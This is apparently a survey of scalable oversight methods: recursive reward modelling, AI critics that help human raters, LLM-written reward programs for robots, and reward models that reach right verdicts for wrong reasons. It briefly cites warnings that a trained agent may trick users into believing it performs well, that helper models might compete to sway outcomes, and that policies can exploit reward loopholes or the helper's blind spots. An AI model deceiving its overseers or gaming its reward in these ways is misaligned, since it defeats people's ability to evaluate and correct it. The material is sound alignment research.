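*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) generalises this idea as recursive reward modelling. Developers train a first agent, $A_1$, on a task simple enough for people to judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps people judge $A_2$ on a harder task, and developers fit the reward model for $A_2$ to these assisted judgements. In general, $A_{k-1}$ helps people judge $A_k$. The index $k$ counts levels of difficulty, not rounds, and developers can repeat the loop of training, judging and refitting any number of times at each level.

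An agent that helps a person judge a task has a different job from the agent that does the task, although both may be copies of one model. Leike and colleagues explain the benefit of this help with an analogy from logic. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes an output $x$ and a person checks whether it is good, which corresponds to the statement $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$. With a helper, the statement becomes $\exists x\,\forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$. If the helper is a critic, this means that some output $x$ withstands every objection $y$. The critic searches for the strongest objection and the person only has to weigh it against the output, so the quality of the verdict depends on how good an objection the critic finds.

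### Judging a novel with help

One of the proposal's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Suppose an editor has to choose between two drafts of 120,000 words each. Reading both at 250 words a minute takes 16 hours and produces a single comparison. With a helper, the editor might instead work from the following material (the details are invented).

| What the editor receives | What the editor still decides |
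|---|---|
| A summary of each plot | Whether the story is interesting and the ending satisfying |
| Pairs of passages that seem to contradict each other | Whether each is a mistake or a narrator who lies on purpose |
| An account of how each main character changes, with quotations | Whether the changes are believable |
| A count of spelling and grammar errors | How much they matter |
| Ten pages from each draft, picked at random | Whether the prose is good |

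This might take two hours. The editor picks the better draft, and the choice goes into the data for the next reward model like any other comparison.

People also have to train the helper, and an editor can't check the summary of a novel without reading the novel. The solution is to train another helper on a smaller task first. An editor checks summaries of single chapters against the chapters, and can then check a summary of the whole book against the chapter summaries. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a helper that wrote chapter summaries for this purpose. At the time, the company's main line of alignment research was based on recursive reward modelling.

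The material has to cover everything that matters. If none of it deals with pacing, the editor's choices will hardly depend on pacing, so training can push the pacing in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for aspects the division leaves out.

### Two assumptions

The proposal assumes that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception to the second assumption, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Asking for an explanation usually helps, because a person can check its steps.

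*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) shows what happens if either of these assumptions is false, though its analysis isn't organised around them. If reward models can't learn people's intentions well enough, the trained agent pursues something else. Hubinger draws the recursive version as a tree in which a person consults a helper, whose own training came from a person consulting an earlier helper, and so on. The damage can spread through this tree because every helper has learned from a reward model that may be wrong. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether such a tree would do what people want. Its behaviour is harder to predict than that of a tree made up only of people, and helpers that care about the final result might compete to influence it.

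If judging an outcome is not easier than producing it, people cannot tell a good outcome from one that only looks good. Hubinger warns that even with unlimited training, the agent may trick the user into thinking it is doing a good job. A trained model that helps people judge solves this problem only if people can judge the help it gives.

Leike and colleagues also left open whether errors grow from level to level. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let $e_k$ be the share of wrong judgements at level $k$, and suppose that each level adds a share $b$ of its own and passes on $a$ times the errors of the level below:

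$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + b.$$

If $b$ is 2 percentage points, $e_1$ is 2 per cent and $a = 0.5$, the error rate does not exceed 4 per cent at any level. If $a = 1.2$ instead, it reaches about 15 per cent at the fifth level. Leike and colleagues hoped to reduce errors by using several agents at once or training agents to find and correct mistakes.

### Early experiments with trained critics

OpenAI tested a single level of help in 2022 and again in 2024, using models that write critiques. The models are long out of date, but both experiments, like newer experiments, had to deal with the lack of a complete list of an output's real flaws.

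In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on human critiques of summaries that answered a question about a longer text. They then asked raters to list the flaws in a summary. Half the time, raters worked alone. Otherwise they saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Because the researchers knew what the hidden flaws were, they could check whether raters found them.

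| Result | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Across all the summaries, raters found about 50 per cent more flaws with help. Invented flaws did not become noticeably more common, according to the people who had written the misleading summaries and knew where the flaws were. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The forum commentary *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, whose author had previously worked with the team, described the help as slight and the study as promising but not yet convincing.

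The critic also failed to put into words some of the problems it could detect, so a rater who saw only its critiques would have missed them. Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries, then chose between them either by the model's own score for whether a summary contained flaws or by how serious people found the model's critiques. Choosing by the score gave better results, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, choosing by the critiques gave better results.

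Saunders and colleagues also found little sign that critiques were easier to judge than summaries. People agreed about 75 per cent of the time when they compared two critiques, the same as when they compared two summaries. The paper added that some tasks may be impossible to break down into easier ones. For example, to judge a plan for dealing with climate change, people need answers to economic questions, and those answers may in turn depend on predictions about climate change.

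McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The ranking was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

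CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and often deleted comments but less often added any. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and much more thorough than those of unaided contractors. Their rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints was lower than CriticGPT's but higher than that of unaided contractors.

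Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one that maximized

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

The researchers did not know which value of $\lambda$ would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect judgements and train a policy separately for each value.

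McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had already marked "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who saw the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6 per cent of the answers rated "flawless". This comparison probably overstates the benefit of critiques, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique can also lead a rater to lower a fair rating.

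Neither study trained a new policy on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own, which might make the policy worse.

### Critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than finding the flaw, judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. People answered directly, after seeing two other people's answers, or after also seeing two critiques of those answers. In these three conditions, accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 66 to 83 to 91 per cent, and a further layer of critiques raised it to 94. On English reading questions, it rose from 49 to 58 to 61 per cent, and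 to 67 with the further layer.

Some of this gain came from combining more people's work. A verdict based on two answers and two critiques takes about as much total effort as five separate answers. In mathematics, a majority vote among five answers was right 82 per cent of the time, so the critiques improved accuracy beyond what the added effort explains. In English, a vote among critiques that took the same total effort was right 61 per cent of the time, which matched the result with the extra layer.

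On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44 per cent alone and 69 per cent when they saw answers from the language model Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 63 per cent by itself. Adding the model's critiques raised their score to 70 per cent, but adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 66, so most of the benefit came from seeing the answers. Exam questions have a correct answer, so the result may not carry over to a concept such as good writing.

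### A code reviewer in daily use

By December 2025, OpenAI was automatically reviewing all proposed changes to its own code with a successor to CriticGPT that can search a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they wanted comments that were worth a programmer's time. The expected value of a comment is

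$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost it saves if so, $V$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these costs are 30, 10 and 20 minutes. The value is then $50p - 30$, so a comment is worth making only if it is more than 60 per cent likely to be correct. The reviewer should not mention a suspected bug that is as likely as not to be real.

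Programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer did not mention. OpenAI trains its code-writing model with separate automatic checks, which catch more mistakes but raise more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that one system can't do both jobs well. If the model learned to score well with the checker that people also rely on, its code might become overcautious or stylised.

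### Breaking intent into small questions

A helper can also be useful before there is an output to judge. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system for people who want a website but can't write a full specification. It takes a one-line request and divides the project into a tree of topics. For each topic, it mostly asks the user to choose between options or rank them, though the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, it summarises what it has learned and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes a requirements document. An editor could similarly answer questions such as whether the reader should learn the murderer's name before the detective does.

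To test the system, Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed specifications for 37 websites and treated each as the user's true intent. One language model played the user, and another measured how many of the intended requirements appeared in the final document. With GPT-5, the document contained 67 per cent of them, against 50 per cent after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 55 and 36 per cent, which gives the paper's headline relative improvement of 54 per cent. But Gemini scored 46 per cent when it asked no questions, so the ordinary conversation was a weak baseline. Only one real user took part, on ten cases, and those scores also rose as the user answered more questions.

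Zhou and colleagues also used the answers as a reward. They trained the questioning model to receive fewer "don't care" replies, and the average score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a reward from a judge that could see the full specification raised it to 55.9 per cent. A model could also avoid "don't care" replies by asking only about obvious matters, so this reward might stop working if training continued for much longer. The researchers warn that because each answer influences the later questions, an early misunderstanding can lead the system to settle on the wrong goal even when the user answers every question honestly.

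### How a helper directs attention

The helper model's output determines what the rater notices. In the novel example, every sentence of the plot summary could be accurate, and the editor might still not learn that the ending makes no sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

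Mistakes from a shared helper model are worse for a reward model than ordinary rater error. If three raters each make independent mistakes on 20 per cent of outputs, their majority vote is wrong on only about 10 per cent. If all three follow a helper that is wrong on 20 per cent, their vote is also wrong on 20 per cent. The policy can then learn to produce the outputs that the helper misjudges.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model's help can make raters less accurate on questions the model gets wrong. The study used almost 4,000 questions, many of them about deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Some raters saw three possible answers from a model, with reasons, in random order. Others worked with a model that split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed.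 Groups of three raters were right on 62.5 per cent of questions without help, 61.7 per cent with the three answers and 64.5 per cent with the split questions. But on questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 37 to 21 per cent with the three answers and from 36 to 22 per cent with the split questions. The study did not assign raters to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

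Splitting the questions was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, as in recursive reward modelling. But on one set of questions, the model filled in 96 per cent of the parts, and people mostly reviewed its answers.

### Limiting the helper's influence

One way to limit this influence is to show raters the evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker and showed each group of raters different parts of its work. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, raters were right 69.3 per cent of the time without help and 73.3 per cent with only search results and quotations. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments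 avoided this harm, but they did no better than unaided raters.

Jain and colleagues then used the fact-checker's verdicts where it was confident and the verdicts of groups of raters with evidence for the rest. This combination was right on 91.3 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the fact-checker alone. However, the model's confidence still determines which sentences people see, so they never review its confident mistakes. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any help, and testing this especially on confidently wrong answers.

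Developers can also have experts judge a random sample without the helper and compare the results with the assisted judgements. Suppose a helper causes raters to overlook a serious flaw in 2 per cent of outputs. If unaided experts always notice the flaw, 150 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If they notice it only 27 per cent of the time, as unaided raters did with hidden flaws in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, reaching the same chance takes about 550 checks. Spot checks therefore work well for flaws an expert will recognise on reading, such as a dull story, but not for the hidden errors that made help necessary. Planting known flaws is a better way to test whether raters catch hidden errors, although McAleese and colleagues caution that the bugs people insert differ from the ones models make.

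These tests may need repeating as raters gain experience. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set of sentences. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, evidence alone no longer helped raters, and showing them all of its work, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

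## Letting a language model write the reward function while people choose among the results

A critic or summariser makes judging easier, but the reward model still has to learn from people's judgements. A language model can instead write the reward function as a short computer program. Developers train a policy with each program it writes, and people judge how the policies behave. The method comes from robotics and simulated driving, where a simulator supplies the numbers that a program needs, such as speeds and joint angles.

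A reward program usually adds up several parts. A program for driving might add points for keeping to the middle of the lane, subtract points for jerky steering and subtract many more for a crash.

### Revising programs from comments or from a score

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round. The researchers trained a policy on it and showed a user a video of the result, and GPT-4 revised the program based on the user's written comments. A four-legged robot trained to lie down first did so the wrong way up, and one comment about which way its body should face corrected this. On a cube-stacking task, comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent for some starting programs, but helped much less when the first program was poor. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so ordinary users might have done less well.

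*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the dependence on a lucky first program by having GPT-4 write 16 at a time. The researchers trained a policy on each program and scored each policy with a fitness function, which is code that measures success. GPT-4 then received a record of how each part of the best program's reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 variations on that program. The record can reveal, for example, a part that never changed and so taught the policy nothing. Leaving it out lowered the average score by 28.6 per cent on one set of tasks. The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, so each task needed up to 400 trained policies. The resulting programs beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks.

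### The circularity in an automatic fitness score

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object that Eureka needs a fitness function before it can start. That function must distinguish good behaviour from bad, which is what the reward was meant to do. If developers could write a good measure of human-like driving, they could arguably write a good reward just as easily.

The objection is right about driving but not about every task. In one of Eureka's tasks, opening a cabinet door, the fitness function only checks whether the door has moved past a certain point. That check is easy to write, but a policy can hardly learn from it because an untrained policy's random movements almost never open the door. Eureka turns the check into a reward that also gives credit for steps along the way, such as reaching the handle. This isn't circular, because recognising success in this task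 is much easier than guiding a policy towards it.

Eureka's fitness function for running measured how far a simulated humanoid moved forward at each step. Ma, Liang and colleagues accepted that such a measure might not match what people want, and also trained a humanoid using only a person's written comments to guide revisions of the reward function. They showed 20 people videos of this runner and one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which had a safer and more stable gait, although it was a little slower and would have scored lower on the fitness function.

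### How REvolve searches for a program

REvolve uses people instead of a fitness function. For each task, GPT-4 first writes 16 reward programs from a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables.

1. The system trains one policy on each new program.
2. Raters watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what the policy did well or badly, such as lane keeping or smooth steering.
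3. An Elo calculation, the method that chess federations use to rank players, turns the choices into a fitness score for each policy and its program.
4. The system keeps the better programs, and GPT-4 uses them and the ticked boxes to write 16 more.

GPT-4 writes each new program by mutation or crossover, with equal probability. In mutation, it changes one part of an existing program. In one case, raters had approved of everything except the steering, so GPT-4 changed the smoothness bonus from $e^{-s/0.1}$ to $e^{-(s/0.1)^2}$, where $s$ measures how much the steering varied over recent moves. (These formulas leave out an adjustable constant.) The change raised the bonus for minor corrections, from 0.61 to 0.78 at $s = 0.05$, and lowered it for swerving, from 0.14 to 0.02 at $s = 0.2$. In crossover, GPT-4 combines the best parts of two programs, such as the speed term from one and the steering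 term from the other. On the driving task, using both operations worked best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone.

The programs are divided into 13 sub-populations. To write a new program, the system picks a sub-population, favouring those with high average fitness, and then picks one or two parents from it, favouring the fitter ones. Occasionally a program moves to another sub-population. Keeping the sub-populations separate should stop the descendants of one early successful program from filling the collection, although with 16 programs at the start, there is little more than one per sub-population.

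A new program stays if its fitness is at least the average of its sub-population, whereas Eureka builds only on the best program from the previous round. The more lenient rule keeps programs that are mediocre overall but may contain one good part that a later crossover could use.

### One Elo update

Every policy starts with a score of 1500. If policies $A$ and $B$ have scores $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for $A$ is

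$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After the comparison, $A$'s score becomes

$$\sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A),$$

where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose an established driving policy $A$ has 1560 points and a new policy $B$ has 1500. Then $A$'s expected score is $E_A = 1/(1 + 10^{-0.15}) \approx 0.59$. If raters prefer $B$, then $A$ loses $32 \times 0.59 \approx 19$ points and falls to 1541, while $B$ rises to 1519. If they prefer $A$, it gains only 13 points, because it was already the favourite. If $B$'s sub-population has an average of 1510, beating $A$ lifts $B$ above that average, so REvolve keeps its program.

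Elo scores, like other Bradley-Terry scores, are only relative. In each comparison, one policy gains exactly what the other loses, so the average stays at 1500 however good the policies become. Hazra and colleagues therefore also compare policies from different generations and update all the scores after each generation. This way, raters don't have to grade early, clumsy policies and later, competent ones on one fixed scale.

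The scores are also noisy. Even if all the policies were equally good, updates of this size would give their scores a standard deviation of about 50 points after a few dozen comparisons each.

### Driving, running and opening a door

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run, and using a robotic hand to open a door. Each search ran for seven generations, and ten volunteers each judged 20 pairs of clips per generation, for a total of 1,400 judgements per search. A new group of raters then compared the best policy from each method.

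| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human judgements | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with automatic fitness | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human judgements | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with automatic fitness | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The comparison with Eureka is fair because Hazra and colleagues also built a version of Eureka that used human judgements and trained just as many policies. The gap between REvolve and this version therefore comes from the method of search, and it is modest. By the Elo formula, raters would prefer REvolve's policy in 61 per cent of comparisons for driving, 54 per cent for the humanoid and 60 per cent for the hand. Human judgements helped both methods on all three tasks. Each search was run only twice, so the order of the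 methods is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

Hazra and colleagues also scored the policies with fitness functions they had written themselves, and REvolve again came first among the automated methods. On the hand task, its best program scored 0.81 with human judgements and 0.64 without them, equivalent to opening the door in about 180 steps instead of 300. On driving, the scores were closer, at 0.84 with human judgements and 0.81 without. The automatic score for driving already covered speed, lane position and collisions, so people may have had less to add. GPT-4's instructions also specified smooth driving near the centre of the road at 9 to 10.5 metres per second, so much of the target concept was in the prompt before anyone watched a clip.

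The human driver's lead of 11 Elo points means that raters would prefer the human only 52 per cent of the time, but another test found a much larger difference. The researchers used REvolve's best reward program for driving to train new policies in other simulated places. In the one with heavy traffic, the policy lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the part of the policy that processes images sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which no reward program could fix by itself.

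In that test, the hand-written fitness function gave the human 0.75 and the policy 0.68. The scores are probably so close because the function mostly measures speed and position while the car is still moving. Anyone who relied on it would have badly underestimated the failure, so the objection to Eureka's automatic scores applies to this function too.

### Whether a model can watch the videos

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) included a version of Text2Reward, which Hazra and colleagues did not run. The goal was a policy that wins races in the game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward programs and the system trained policies on five of them. Another model, GPT-4.1, compared the policies in pairs using video and driving data. A person watched only the policy that won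 these comparisons and commented on it.

The researchers ran each version of the system ten times and counted the final policies that stayed within set limits on collisions and time off the track. All ten passed with the person's comments, and three passed when a language model wrote the comments. In the Text2Reward version, where a person commented on a single program per round, eight passed. Comments from a person therefore mattered more than searching over several programs, although all the comments from a person came from one of the researchers, who knew the game well.

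GPT-4.1 was better at choosing between results than the other model was at commenting on them. It agreed with people familiar with the game on 74 per cent of pairs, compared with 79 per cent agreement among those people. When it had only video, its agreement with them fell to 63 per cent. This drop matters for tasks in which style is visible but hard to infer from the simulator's numbers.

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) removed people from the search. ROOT targets styles of movement, such as trotting in a four-legged robot. A reward for moving forward is not enough, because a robot can earn it by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. After each training run, Gemini 3.1 Pro analyses videos of the policy and describes how it falls short. ROOT stores this description in a tree with the reward program, the policy and the reason for the latest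 change. Language models then debate which earlier program to return to and what to change. Failed programs stay in the tree, so the models have a record of what has already gone wrong.

Without this memory, a measure of how accurately the legs followed the requested pattern fell from 51 to 11 per cent, averaged over three of the movements. It fell to 2 per cent when the researchers also removed the video descriptions. Human raters, who saw only the final policies, preferred ROOT's to those of rival methods, including Eureka and Text2Reward, in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, though the low end of that range is about what chance would give.

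Model judges also made mistakes that people who know what a trot looks like would probably catch. A panel of three other models gave one rival's trotting policy 3.9 out of 5 even though its measured accuracy was zero. Sadikoglu and colleagues concluded that such ratings cannot show that the legs move correctly. ROOT relies on a different model's descriptions throughout its search, so any fault that this model misses will remain through every revision.

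### Choosing among scores instead of programs

Model-generated rewards don't have to be programs, and people can choose among them before anyone trains a policy on them. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) did this for a real humanoid robot, on which hundreds of full training runs would be slow and risky. They showed one expert 100 pairs of recorded attempts at a task, side by side and from three camera angles. The expert picked the better attempt in each pair, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contact.

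GPT-5.5 scored the video frames of each attempt from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, repeating this 12 times with some randomness. For each attempt, the researchers chose one of the 12 sets of scores so that the totals matched the expert's verdicts on as many pairs as possible. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce the chosen scores and used it, without further changes, as the reward model for all three tasks.

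The robot attempted each task 100 times per cycle. The reward model rated every short stretch of movement, and the system labelled a stretch as good if it scored in the top 30 per cent of those that began in similar situations. The researchers then fine-tuned the robot's policy on the labelled movements and instructed it to produce good ones. After two cycles, the success rate had risen from 93 to 100 per cent at packing a box, from 70 to 98 at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53 to 96 at passing a plate between its hands.

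It's less clear how much the expert's choices contributed. The 100 pairs involved about 200 attempts, so almost every attempt appeared in only one pair. The researchers could match a verdict unless all 12 totals for the preferred attempt were below all 12 for the other. If both sets of totals came from the same distribution, a verdict would be impossible to match only about once in 2.7 million pairs, even if the expert had tossed a coin. Real totals probably overlap less than this, but a good match on the pairs used for the selection is still weak evidence that the scores capture the expert's standard. A proper test would measure agreement on new pairs. The success rates don't show how much the expert's choices contributed either, because they count completed tasks, and the expert was also judging smoothness and safety.

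### What readable code is worth

A developer can read a reward program line by line, unlike the parameters of a neural network. A rubric is also readable, and a language model can revise one in much the same way. But a program always computes the same thing, while a rubric's effect depends on how another model interprets it.

A careful reader of REvolve's best driving program can find two problems that raters who only watch clips would miss unless they affected the driving. The program sets a penalty of 100 for a crash and 10 for driving too slowly, but its last line limits every total to between −1 and 1, so both penalties come to exactly 1. A crash also ends the run, so the policy loses its future rewards, which may be why the program works anyway. The second problem is that at some speeds the speed term alone is greater than 1, so the policy gets no extra reward for staying in its lane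 or steering smoothly.

Code can also reward only what it can measure. A reward function for driving can use speed, position and steering because the simulator reports them, but nobody has a similar list of variables for good writing. This version of the loop therefore suits movement tasks far better than writing.

Even where the variables exist, the candidates may be too similar for raters' choices to help much. In the Gran Turismo study, the programs were made of nearly the same parts and differed mostly in their weights. If no candidate includes a term for leaving other cars enough room, raters can't vote for one that does. They can ask for the term in a comment, which is another reason to collect comments along with choices.

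### The cost of a policy for every candidate

Each generation of REvolve's driving search took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. A seven-generation search comes to about 5,600 processor-hours for driving and roughly 2,700 for each of the other tasks. Shorter training uses less computing time but can make comparisons between candidates misleading. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained their candidates for only a fifth as long as a finished racing policy, so the comparisons during the search were mostly between policies that were still learning.

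Testing a program on old recordings before training with it would take less computation. If people have compared 100 pairs of clips, a developer can run a new program on the same clips and count how often it gives the preferred clip the higher total reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used GPT-4.1's choices in this way to decide which programs to use for training, but found that the check needed about 100 comparisons to do comfortably better than guessing. Their own searches collected only ten per round. *CoRe* (2026) selects programs purely by their agreement with a vision-language model's preferences. It points out that choosing by task completion can favour a program that teaches a robot to strike with the handle of a hammer. But agreement on old clips has the same weakness as any other test on old outputs.

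*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids the inner training runs by letting a language model revise the robot's behaviour after every trial. This is much faster, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

Training a policy on every candidate program lets raters reject a program when its policy exposes a loophole. Methods that skip this training to save compute lose that advantage. The raters' choices also exert little optimisation pressure, because they choose among about 112 policies over the whole search, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can make thousands of adjustments towards whatever a model of their preferences overrates.

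REvolve doesn't save human effort, however. Its 1,400 pairs of 30-second clips take more than 11 hours to watch, even if both clips in a pair play at once. Christiano and colleagues had already trained simulated robots with a learned reward model using 700 comparisons per task, most of which took a few seconds each. Hazra and colleagues nonetheless argue that learning a reward model would take far more data than REvolve, and cite a video collection of 650,000 clips as a guide.

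The longer clips let raters judge how a policy handles a whole turn, but they are still short for judging safety. If a policy makes one dangerous mistake in every ten minutes of driving, a 35-second clip would include it about 6 per cent of the time. Over 25 comparisons, the mistake would probably appear once or twice, and each resulting loss would lower the policy's score by less than 32 points, whether the car had brushed a kerb or hit a pedestrian.

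## Teaching the reward model people's reasons as well as their verdicts

REvolve's raters could tick boxes to explain their choices. But when a reward model is trained only on verdicts, its data show which answer won and not why, so it can learn to score the right answer higher for a reason the raters would reject.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is kind and gives its advice in a bulleted list. The other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. The first is better because of its empathy. A reward model also picks the first, but gives the bulleted list as its reason. Its verdict counts as correct, but a policy trained with this reward model could learn to answer upset users with bulleted lists.

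The mistake is visible only because this is a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes a critique of both answers before picking one. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, with no explanation.

### How often right verdicts have wrong reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons 19 language models gave for their verdicts with those of human experts. GPT-5 broke each expert's explanation into separate points, and every model listed its five most important reasons. A model's score was the share of the expert's points that its reasons matched, and each reason could match only one point. The best models scored about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50 per cent lower.

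In one case, a user wanted adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The expert noted that the worse answer left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that the better answer left out the idea of playing "in advance". Both models picked the same winner, but o3 found three of these four points and o3-mini found none. o3-mini credited the better answer for its emoji and for a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters, which it didn't check.

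A perfect score isn't a realistic target, since two experts who agree on the winner may give different reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, checked only whether a model's critique broadly agreed with the human one. They found flawed critiques behind 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 per cent of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. These models are now old, and Lai and colleagues found lower rates of flawed critiques in stronger ones.

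On mathematics problems, the same models rarely reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning. A mathematics problem has many possible answers, but a comparison has only two. Suppose a judge has sound reasons for a share $q$ of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+q}{2}, \qquad \text{share of correct verdicts that are luck} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

If a reward model agrees with people on 80 per cent of pairs, $q$ is 0.6. The model might therefore have good reasons for its verdicts on only 60 per cent of pairs, and have reached a quarter of its correct verdicts by luck.

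Training a model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its match with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Checking an answer for specific faults takes more work than praising it, and training only on verdicts gives no extra reward for doing so.

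Lai and colleagues found signs that a reward model's bad reasons can harm the policy trained on it. They compared two reward models that agreed with human verdicts on 74.7 and 74.1 per cent of pairs in one collection. The first gave wrong reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, and the second for 40 per cent. When the researchers trained a policy on each, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the first policy's performance on other tests collapsed while the second's kept improving. The two reward models also differed in size and training, so the reasons may not fully explain the collapse. The measure of bad reasons also probably favours Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons, or compiled them from human reviews, and then judged whether each model's reasons matched. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rate of any model tested.

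### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues train a generative reward model to give the same reasons people gave for their choices. Their method, RM-NLHF, uses HelpSteer3, a public collection of comparisons in which people explained their preferences in writing. For each pair, the reward model writes a critique and a verdict. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, then extracts the core arguments from the human critique and the reward model's, counting only those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves.

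GPT-5-mini next counts how many arguments match. To match, two arguments must make the same point about the same answer, and each argument can match only once. If the human critique has $h$ core arguments, the model's has $g$, and $m$ of them match, then precision is $m/g$, recall is $m/h$, and their F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g+h}.$$

The reward is −1 for an output in the wrong format and 0 for a wrong verdict. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus $\lambda$ of up to 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5.

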